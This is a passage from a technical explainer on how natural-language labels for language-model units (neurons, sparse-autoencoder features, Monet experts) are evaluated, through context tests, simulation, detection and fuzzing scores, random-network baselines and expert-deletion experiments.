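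They also report that, in a sample of ten million tokens, 15% of an autoencoder's about 131,000 features were never active with 256-token contexts, but only 5% were never active with 1,024-token contexts, the length used in its training. Some features may therefore need a long context to become active. The choice of text mattered at least as much, since only 1% of the features were never active with 256-token contexts from a collection closer to the training data.

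### Repeated text and the start of a document

Excerpts are weaker evidence for a label if several come from the same document. In Monet's "Expertise" list, seven of the nine rows highlight "pert" in "Expertise:", each time after a line break and a dash. Nearby words include "by natural causes", "Iraqi nuclear" and "Biological warfare". The seven rows look like they come from a single web page about scientists and how they died. If so, they show that the expert responds to a heading repeated on that page, and only the other two rows, with "Scientist" and "scholarship", are independent evidence for the label.

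The same passage can also appear twice in a list. A "Psychology" list (expert 29,260) has 19 rows but only 14 distinct passages, because five passages appear twice, once for "ps" and once for "y", two successive fragments of words beginning with "psycho". The excerpts are so short that it takes careful reading to notice the repetition.

*The Expert Strikes Back* avoids this problem by taking only one random sequence from each document. This doesn't remove standard text that appears on many websites, such as the supplement disclaimer. The paper treats labels as tentative because a short description can hide accidental properties of the text collection.

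The beginning of a document can also create a false pattern. In the "Economics" list with "Obama" and "Ins" (expert 101,512), all five rows that highlight "Ins" show it right after a start-of-document marker. The expert may therefore respond to "Ins" as the opening of a document, whatever the subject.

The same question arises for a "Python" expert in the code model. In 18 of its 23 rows, the highlighted word is "from" at the start of a file, so the label "first word of a file" would also fit most of the list. Four other rows highlight "from" on a later line, which favours the published label, "Python".

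Few units seem to respond to position alone. EleutherAI found that, in every layer of GPT-2, less than 0.1% of autoencoder features had activity that depended strongly on a token's position in the text. Its search might have missed a unit that responds to one particular token at the start of a document, as the "Economics" expert may do.

### Deleting and replacing earlier text

Researchers can test which earlier words affect an activation by changing them and running the model again. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automates this for single neurons. The method takes a neuron's 20 strongest examples, each 1,024 tokens long, and finds the token with the highest activation in each one. It removes all the tokens after that token, which can't have affected its activation, and all the tokens before it. Then it restores the earlier tokens one at a time, starting with the nearest,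 until the activation is at least half of its original value.

The same procedure would work with routing scores. Suppose Monet's "Bayesian" expert gave these results for the row with "algorithm that, using a Bayesian approach", where the published score for "Bay" is 58.58%. The shorter texts and their scores are invented:

| Text given to the model | Score on "Bay" |
|---|---|
| "Bay" | 4% |
| "a Bay" | 5% |
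| "using a Bay" | 9% |
| "that, using a Bay" | 10% |
| "algorithm that, using a Bay" | 41% |

Half of the original score is about 29%, so the procedure would stop at "algorithm". The next step is to replace each remaining word with a neutral padding token and calculate

importance = 1 − (activation with the word replaced) / (activation before)

If removing "algorithm" cut the score from 41% to 6%, the word's importance would be 1 − 6/41 = 0.85. If removing "using" cut it only to 38%, that word's importance would be 0.07. The expert would then seem to depend on a technical word before "Bay" rather than on the grammar of the phrase.

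Finally, Foote and colleagues use a smaller language model to suggest substitutes for the important words, and keep those that leave the neuron at least half as active as before. In the example, "method" and "model" might work in place of "algorithm", while "restaurant" might not. This step extends the test beyond the sentences in the text collection. The resulting graph shows the tokens on which a neuron is active and the earlier words needed to activate it. One graph describes a neuron that is active on "except" after any of several particular words.

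In *N2G*, a shorter paper on the same method, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how well the graphs predict neuron activity. For 50 random neurons in each layer of a six-layer model, they built a graph from half of the neuron's 20 strongest examples and tested it on the other half. The average F1 fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last. Neurons in early layers often needed only one of a few particular words before the token, while later neurons responded to broader subjects, such as software licensing, that many different words can indicate. Because the test used only the strongest examples, it doesn't show how well the graphs predict weaker activity.

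For an expert like the one that is active on "Ins", deleting all the earlier text moves the token to the start of the document, and the new position could itself change the activation. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length keeps the token in its original position. Replacing one word at a time can make important words seem unimportant. If "statistics" and "algorithm" are each enough to activate the expert, replacing only one of them changes little.

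EleutherAI later tested whether features depend on context at all. For features that are active on only a few different tokens, it placed each token among 19 random ones and counted how often the feature was still active. A substantial share of the features it sampled from early GPT-2 layers passed this test, so a short excerpt hides little about them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way to find context-dependent neurons, though only in a model's first layer. The method uses a single text for calibration instead of a large collection, so its results are less likely to reflect a collection's peculiarities.

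Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, measured the effect of context on a whole model by tracking how its predictions change as it receives more of the earlier text. Their method needs only the model's output probabilities. Plotting a single unit's activation against context length would show how far back its cues lie, and therefore how long an excerpt has to be to include them.

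### The same token without the activity

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and look for other occurrences of the same token. If a unit is active on "Bay" in some texts and inactive in others, comparing the two groups can reveal which context activates the unit. A list of top examples includes only texts where the unit is active.

Adding random texts on which the unit is inactive doesn't solve this, as Paulo and colleagues point out, because the token is unlikely to occur in them. Suppose "Bay" makes up one in 50,000 tokens. A hundred random excerpts of 32 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, so there is only a 6% chance that "Bay" appears at all. From these excerpts, a researcher could not tell whether the unit responds to "Bay" anywhere or only in texts about statistics. The researcher has to search for texts that contain the token, including cases such as "Michael Bay" and "Hudson Bay".

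EleutherAI has proposed two ways to make such comparisons. One replaces the token with a synonym on which the feature is inactive, to check whether the label names the right words. The other keeps the token and has a language model rewrite the relevant context, to check whether the label specifies that context too narrowly or too broadly.

Monet's two lists with "Bay" lack this comparison. The lowest score in the "Bayesian" list is 47.12%. If each list shows its expert's highest scores, the "Bayesian" expert could score 45% on "Bay Area" without that text appearing in its list. Likewise, the lowest score in expert 48,936's list is 37.87%, so that expert could score up to 37.87% on "Bayesian". Printing both experts' scores on both kinds of text would show how sharply they separate the two meanings.

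## How is a label tested on new text?

Researchers test a label by using it to predict a unit's activity on texts that were not used to write it. Language models usually do this work. The explainer reads examples and writes the label, and the scorer uses the label to make the predictions.

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the label. Precision is low when the label is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

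### Simulating activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first widely used test of this kind in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 then received only a label and some excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

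Suppose a neuron's activations on the five tokens "Road", "Springfield", ",", "Virginia" and "221" are 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0. A scorer given the label "U.S. States" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97. If it put the 10 on "Springfield" instead, the correlation would be zero. Doubling all the predictions doesn't change the correlation, because only their relative strengths matter.

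In its announcement "Language models can explain neurons in language models", OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and acknowledged that they were worse than labels written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually score only a few excerpts per unit, half from the unit's strongest activations and half chosen at random. This sampling favours labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict activity on every "stop", but its predictions would still correlate highly with the real activations, because "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" in all the strong excerpts and seldom appears in the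 random ones.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels against a stricter standard, which requires a neuron to be active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated simulation scores for autoencoder features using only random excerpts, and concluded that its high scores were not due to the excerpts with strong activations.

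### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI replaced the prediction of activation strengths with two yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI made the wrongly marked excerpts by taking excerpts that activate the feature and marking other tokens at random.

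| Method | What the scorer sees with the label | What it predicts | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | New excerpts, divided into tokens | The activation on each token | The label points to the wrong token | The label is too broad |
| Detection | Whole excerpts without marks | Whether any token is active | The label names the wrong subject or context | The label points to the wrong token in the right excerpt |
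| Fuzzing | Excerpts with some tokens marked | Whether the marks are right | The label points to the wrong token | The label leaves out the necessary context |

The label "the word 'stop'" would do well in fuzzing. Every correct mark is on "stop" and every wrong mark is on something else, so the scorer can tell them apart even though the label omits "don't" and "won't". Detection would reveal the missing context, but only if some of the inactive excerpts contain "stop". A label that names the right tokens without the right context tends to score well in fuzzing and worse in detection, especially if the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

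Both tests also need far fewer input tokens than simulation. For 100 excerpts, Paulo and colleagues needed about 17,000 tokens for detection and 20,000 for fuzzing, compared with 105,000 to 497,000 for simulation.

When EleutherAI tested fuzzing, the scorer mostly agreed with detection on correctly marked excerpts but failed badly on wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. The effect of such a failure on the score depends on how many wrongly marked excerpts the test contains.

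### How the test mix changes the score

Consider a scorer that ignores the label and always answers "active". If a share p of the examples is active, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A useless scorer that marks every example as active gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half the examples are active and 0.26 when 15% are. In its 2024 tests, EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 inactive excerpts per feature, which would give this scorer 0.83. EleutherAI instead reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples, which is 0.5 for this scorer in any mix.

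The mix affects useful labels too. If a label fits a share t of the active examples and a share f of the inactive ones, then

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The next table shows this for a label that fits 90% of active examples and 1% of inactive ones. In the last row, the share of active tokens is 0.041%, the Llama feature's activation density on Neuronpedia.

| Share of active examples | F1 if the scorer always answers "active" | Precision of the label | F1 of the label |
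|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (50 of 70) | 0.83 | 99.6% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 94.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.041% | 0.0008 | 3.6% | 0.07 |

In a million tokens of ordinary text, this feature is active on 410. The label fits 369 of them, but it also fits about 9,996 (1%) of the 999,590 inactive tokens. The feature is therefore active on only 3.6% of the 10,365 tokens that the label fits. To reach a precision of 50%, the label could fit at most one in about 2,700 inactive tokens.

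The label "U.S. States" has a precision of 3.6%, which means the feature is inactive on about 96% of the tokens that fit it. Someone who read the label above a list and expected the feature to be active on most state names would be wrong. The label is still informative, because a token that fits it is 87 times as likely as a random token to activate the feature.

Counting excerpts instead of tokens reduces the problem. If activations were spread evenly, about 1.3% of 32-token excerpts would contain an active token. A label that fits 90% of those excerpts and 1% of the others would have a precision of 54%. Activations in real text often cluster, so fewer excerpts would contain one and the precision would be lower.

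Tests nevertheless commonly use equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each to compare labelling methods, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 of each, following Neuronpedia's version of the tests. These tests measure how well a label separates active excerpts from random ones, but they give little information about rare false positives. If a label fits none of 50 random inactive excerpts, it could still fit up to 5.8% of all inactive excerpts, at the 95% confidence level. At that upper limit, precision in the excerpt example would be only 17% on ordinary text.

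### Which measures notice a wrong label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 measures from earlier work and standard statistics into one framework. Each measure compares a unit's activation on every input with a record of which inputs fit the label. The paper gives an example with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on only the first three, so the right label is "pet". But "animal" also has a recall of 1 because it fits every active picture, and "dog" also has a precision of 1 because the unit is active on every dog, so neither measure alone identifies the right label. F1 combines precision and recall, and it scores "pet" highest, at 1, compared with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

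Two tests extend this idea to real units. The missing-labels test starts with the correct label and randomly removes half of the inputs that fit it, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until twice as many fit, which makes the label too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, using image and language models in eight settings. To pass, a measure needed a share above 90% in both tests, and also in calculations for ideal units that match a concept perfectly.

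| Measure | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap (inputs that fit and activate, divided by inputs that do either) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
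| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Pearson correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Pearson correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

Recall can't fall when more inputs fit the label, so it fails the extra-labels test on every unit. Checking a label only against top-activating examples measures recall, so it would give the overly broad label "animal" a perfect score. The difference in mean activation, a common way of choosing a unit for a concept, often fails to penalise a label that is too narrow.

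Most failures occur because the units are rarely active. For an ideal unit with a density of 0.041%, doubling the number of tokens that fit its label lowers precision to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. But the extra tokens are a tiny share of all the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.9998, which is too small a change to count.

The same calculation shows why F1 can be misleading on a balanced test. If the doubled label fits an extra 0.041% of inactive tokens, a test with 50 random inactive tokens would include one of these false positives only about 2% of the time. F1 passes the framework's tests when inputs appear in their natural proportions, but that result doesn't apply to a test where half the examples are active. The choice of sample does change the result for correlation, which passes on random inputs but fails when half the sample comes from the strongest activations,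 as in OpenAI's scoring.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose function is known, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They checked how well each measure ranked correct unit-label pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and F1 scored 0.81. Recall scored only 0.67, and correlation scored 0.66 when half the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly and half were random. Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can change it a great deal.

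The framework usually counts a unit as active only when its activation is among its highest, for example in the top 5%. In the earlier example with 5,000 active tokens, the label "U.S. States" has a recall of 100% if only the 40 strongest count as active, but 23% if all 5,000 do. Some papers also swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit. Neuronpedia's code calls the detection test "eleuther_recall", although the test includes inactive excerpts.

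### New texts that resemble the examples

A researcher who has too few relevant inactive texts can write new texts. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from each label and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of labels, the texts did not activate the feature. The label may be wrong, the model may have written unsuitable texts, or the feature may be inactive on much of the concept.

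Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated new texts without using the label. For each feature, they collected the ten excerpts that activated it most strongly and five more sampled with a preference for higher activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten texts similar to these excerpts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Adding an automatically written label to the prompt had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

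Sensitivity measures how often a feature is active on texts that fit its label, so it corresponds to the label's precision. Elsewhere in statistics, "sensitivity" normally means recall. The difference comes from whether one treats the feature or the label as the detector.

The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. A label can therefore score highly in such a test even though its feature is inactive on most texts of the kind the label describes.

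Ten texts per feature give a rough estimate. If a feature is active on 80% of such texts, it would still have about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 may not be as insensitive as they look. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less would be under 1 in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23 lowest cases.

The new texts might also have missed the concept. To check this, annotators rated texts without knowing whether they were real examples, failed new texts or texts written for another feature. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of real examples, and rated only one failed text "unrelated". Most failures were therefore probably due to the features rather than the new texts, at least for concepts that people could recognise.

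One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific feature for algebra is active instead. Absorption would fit the finding that larger autoencoders have less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of autoencoder.

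These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues shortened the excerpts to about 21 tokens and excluded features that often became inactive as a result, along with features that were rarely active. Of 10,000 features sampled from the largest autoencoder, 2,061 remained. Many of the excluded features may need a long context to activate, and the excluded features could be more or less sensitive than those that remained.

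### Tests without a label, and agreement with people

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using labels. A person or language model sees five excerpts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. The four active excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, so the task can also test weak activations. The intruder has random tokens highlighted so that the highlighting alone doesn't identify it.

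Paulo and Belrose solved the puzzles themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their success rate was below 30% for one in seven features. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well and badly on largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its success rates and theirs. On a smaller set, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87, though each feature had only three to five puzzles. People mostly did better than Claude, so Claude probably didn't rely on patterns too obscure for them.

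The intruder test doesn't penalize a feature for a badly written label, but it can't confirm any particular label. A random intruder would stand out from four excerpts about Maxwell and Einstein whether the unit responds to physicists or to electromagnetism. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT also had coherent top examples, so those directions might pass an intruder test too.

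A more demanding human test uses an intruder that resembles the real examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave three people a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and a semantically similar one that didn't activate it. With labels from the paper's own method, which scored best, people picked the activating text for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Similar inactive texts test a label's precision better than random ones do, but this test includes only strong activations.

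People can also rate labels directly. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 labels described the activity in about 700 excerpts, then compared the ratings with automated scores. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The ratings measure how well a label fits the excerpts shown, so a label that is too broad could still get a 4.

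### The same scores from random networks

A label can pass these tests even if the unit reflects nothing the model learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of similar size and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

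In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which rules out the possibility that autoencoder features score well whatever their input.

An untrained network still gives the same token similar vectors in different texts. A feature can therefore be active on "stop" and little else, and the label "the word 'stop'" predicts its activity well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the average label score didn't reflect this difference.

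Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the gap between trained and random models was larger for their smaller models. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but their result shows that a high average score isn't enough to identify those features.

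*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the autoencoder but kept the trained language model. In the version that did best, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. The paper labelled 200 features from each autoencoder and tested each label on 50 sequences where the feature was active and 50 random sequences where it was inactive. Average accuracy was 0.88 for the partly random version and 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

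However, the directions in this version were only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still move the features a long way towards meaningful directions. Training could also adjust the encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature.

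Another version fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. This version comes closest to testing whether random activity can receive a good label, and its results were much weaker. About 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper presents its findings as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a final judgment against sparse autoencoders.

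Comparing Monet with an untrained copy would be informative too. The copy would also give "Virginia" similar vectors in different texts, and some of its experts might have tidy lists of top tokens. Counting such lists in random samples of experts from both models would show how much of the tidiness comes from training.

### Would the same label get the same score again?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of autoencoder features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

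reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means the changes affect scores much more than the differences between features do. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the result for the small model Pythia-160M first, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

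| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text collection | 0.03; 0.16 | 0.15; 0.41 | 0.08; 0.02 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02; −0.05 | 0.18; 0.07 | 0.35; 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.57; 0.44 | 0.75; 0.85 | 0.30; 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86; 0.93 | 0.82; 0.93 | 0.24; 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores depend heavily on which examples the researcher draws, and very little on how the label is worded. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random lists of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average with around 250 features in each experiment. Average scores still stayed fairly steady. For Pythia, average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 across four text collections.

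Some variation between text collections is legitimate, because a feature may respond to a concept in prose and to something else in code. Reliability can also be low when all the features are about equally good, because there is then little variance between them. Each text collection had only 320,000 tokens, so a feature with a density of 0.041% would be active on about 130 tokens, and a larger sample might give steadier results.

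Even so, a score from a single draw is weak evidence that one label is better than another. Fuzzing is the hardest case to judge because it agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, but here its scores changed even when only the wording of the label did. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. EleutherAI's tests support that advice, since the scorer had trouble with wrongly marked excerpts.

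### Monet's descriptions of its own experts

For two experts, Park and colleagues had a chat version of Monet write the descriptions itself. They gave it a question about the meaning of the word X and the beginning of an answer, "Sure! The meaning of the word X is". They replaced X with an average of the vectors of tokens that activate the expert. The model then completed the sentence without seeing any text examples.

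Expert 232,717 has the heading "Cartilage", and all eight of its top examples are about cartilage. The model wrote four descriptions of the expert. The first begins "A thin, flexible, and protective membrane", and two others are also about outer layers or coverings. The remaining one, about an often gelatinous substance that supports living cells and tissues, comes closest to describing cartilage, a firm tissue that cushions joints and supports parts of the body such as the nose and ears. None of the four names cartilage or mentions joints, but Park and colleagues present them as the model explaining the expert as "Cartilage".

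One description for expert 51, "Expertise", is about a person with a particular skill, which suits the heading reasonably well. Another fits less well because it is about a member of a group or organization, which could describe almost anyone.

Averaging many vectors may be part of the problem, because it could preserve what the contexts have in common, such as living tissue, and lose what distinguishes cartilage from skin or a cell wall. The descriptions might also reflect what a 1.4-billion-parameter model can generate rather than what the expert responds to.

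Detection would expose the mismatch, because a scorer given the membrane description would probably predict activity on "the membrane around the heart" but not on "compression of the articular cartilage", where the expert's routing score is 97.20%. Adding texts about tendons, skin and cell membranes would show whether "Cartilage" itself is too narrow. Park and colleagues offer the descriptions only as qualitative examples and say that how to evaluate them quantitatively is an open question.

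## Does changing the unit confirm the label?

A label can predict a unit's activity perfectly and still not describe how the unit affects the model's output. To measure that effect, researchers change the unit and run the model again on the same text. Deleting a unit, usually by setting its activation or routing score to zero, tests whether the model depends on it. Amplifying a unit, by fixing its activation at a high value, tests what it can make the model produce. The two tests can give different results. For example, amplifying a unit might make the model produce state names, even though the model names states just as well after the unit is deleted.

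### Deleting Monet's programming-language experts

Park and colleagues tested whole groups of experts in this way. In the Monet model trained on code, they deleted all the experts that their rule had assigned to one programming language, then had the model attempt problems in six languages. The score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

| Experts deleted | Number deleted | Score in that language before | Score after | Average change in the other five languages |
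|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Deleting the Python experts removed nearly all of the Python score, lowering it by 30.6 points. The number of experts deleted doesn't explain the drop. The JavaScript group is three times as large as the Python group, but deleting it lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points and the Python score by 0.2.

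Without the Python experts, the model may have lost its knowledge of Python, or only its tendency to continue a Python file in Python. The scores don't distinguish between these, because the model would fail the tests in both cases. In one published example, the original model correctly completes a Python function that returns the length of a string, while the model without the Python experts writes a C-style main function. In another, the model without those experts writes a shell script that starts a web server.

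### Exam questions in 14 domains

With the general 1.4-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues deleted the experts for one MMLU domain at a time and measured accuracy in all 14 domains. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B combined with a sparse autoencoder, with OLMoE, and with a dense model of about Monet's size that uses the Llama architecture. Averaging over the 14 deletions gives these changes in percentage points:

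| Model | Domain of the deleted units | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoder, compared with Gemma 2 alone | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoder, compared with the same combination before any deletion | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense Llama model | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Monet's deletions were the most selective on average. The loss of accuracy in the target domain ranged from 5.5 points in chemistry and 4.7 in biology to 0.8 in law and 0.4 in "Other". These numbers are hard to interpret because Monet's accuracy was already low. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Monet scored 25.3% in mathematics before any deletion, so the fall to 22.2% can hardly be a loss of mathematical knowledge. The 4.1-point loss in engineering was six of the domain's 145 questions.

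For Gemma 2, most of the damage came from replacing the model's own activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which lowered the score by 3.9 points before anyone deleted a feature. Deleting the features then changed almost nothing, even in the target domain. Park and colleagues attribute the broad losses to reconstruction, but their main figure combines both effects. The experiment therefore shows that using this autoencoder reduces performance, but it provides little evidence about whether the autoencoder's features mix domains.

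The comparison with OLMoE is also uneven, because its experts were chosen by a looser rule. One of the OLMoE deletions was still quite selective, lowering the model's score by 9.5 points in computer science and only 0.4 elsewhere, compared with 1.1 and 0.5 for Monet. The dense model lost nearly three times as large a share of its units as Monet did, so the larger deletion may explain some of the wider damage. A fairer comparison would try several rules on each model, adjust the size of each deletion until scores in the target domain fall equally, and then compare the losses elsewhere.

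### Deleting experts for toxicity

Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose routing scores correlated with the toxicity of the text. They gave Monet 1,200 challenging prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation, and expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The table shows the results for toxic prompts and average performance on eight standard benchmarks.

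| Experts deleted | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 92.6% | 0.478 |
| 1.0% | 0.767 | 90.9% | 0.479 |
| 4.1% | 0.657 | 76.8% | 0.478 |
| 14.4% | 0.552 | 56.4% | 0.467 |

Deleting 4.1% of the experts made the output less toxic without measurably lowering benchmark scores. On ToxiGen, the other collection of prompts, deleting 5.4% of the experts lowered the classifier's score for hateful prompts from 0.642 to 0.504 and the benchmark average to 0.473. Deleting 15.0% lowered the classifier's score to 0.430 and the benchmark average to 0.455.

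The experts with the strongest correlations were not clearly the most influential. On ToxiGen, deleting only experts with correlations above 0.2 left the score practically unchanged, at 0.643. The score fell when the deletion also included experts with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2.

A lower toxicity score can also mean the text makes less sense. In one example, a sentence originally continues with a swear word. After the largest deletion, it ends in "airplanes and let us test them in practice!" The benchmarks would not detect this kind of change because they test how well the model chooses between given answers, not the quality of its free text.

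### What a group deletion can support

Park and colleagues do not report deleting an equal number of random experts as a control. The results for other languages partly make up for this, since deleting 175,082 JavaScript experts hardly affected the Python score. Losing 57,162 experts is therefore not enough by itself to ruin that score. But the rule selects JavaScript experts that are much less active on Python, so deleting them removes little of the computation on Python text. A stricter control would delete generalist experts that receive the same total routing weight on Python text as the Python experts do. If the Python score also fell to about 1, the original result would show only that the model depends on the experts it uses most.

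*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) deletes neurons inside ordinary experts and includes controls of equal size. Deleting the neurons ranked most important for a domain causes large losses on that domain's tasks, while deleting the same number of low-importance neurons causes small ones. The study also compares random deletions. The results are good evidence that the tasks depend on the top-ranked neurons, but not that those neurons serve only one domain, because a neuron that ranks highly for several domains stays in the set for each of them.

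Even a perfectly controlled group deletion supports only the rule that selected the group, not the label of any one unit in it. The Python score could have fallen just as far if 40,000 of the 57,162 Python experts had no effect on it. The toxicity experiment probably deleted at least one expert that had no effect on toxicity. This expert's top examples are about herbs and supplements, but its correlation of 0.34 put it in the deleted group at every threshold. The drop in toxicity doesn't show that this expert contributed to it. None of these experiments tests expert 73,329 or its label, "U.S. States".

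### Changing one unit, or a few

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 neurons by prediction and by intervention. For the prediction test, it used 300 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

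The intervention test replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a different text. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the same text again but sets the neuron's activation to its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The study used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover about 27% of GPT-4's labels. Because a single neuron might be too weak to change the answer, the study replaced the activations of increasingly large groups, starting with the neurons whose labels best matched the concept.

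On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer no more often than replacing random neurons did. Only the labels about numbers did better than chance. Replacing neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant tokens had a much stronger effect. In the first layer, replacing the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. So activity can be useful for choosing a group of neurons even when their written labels are not. The study found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer.

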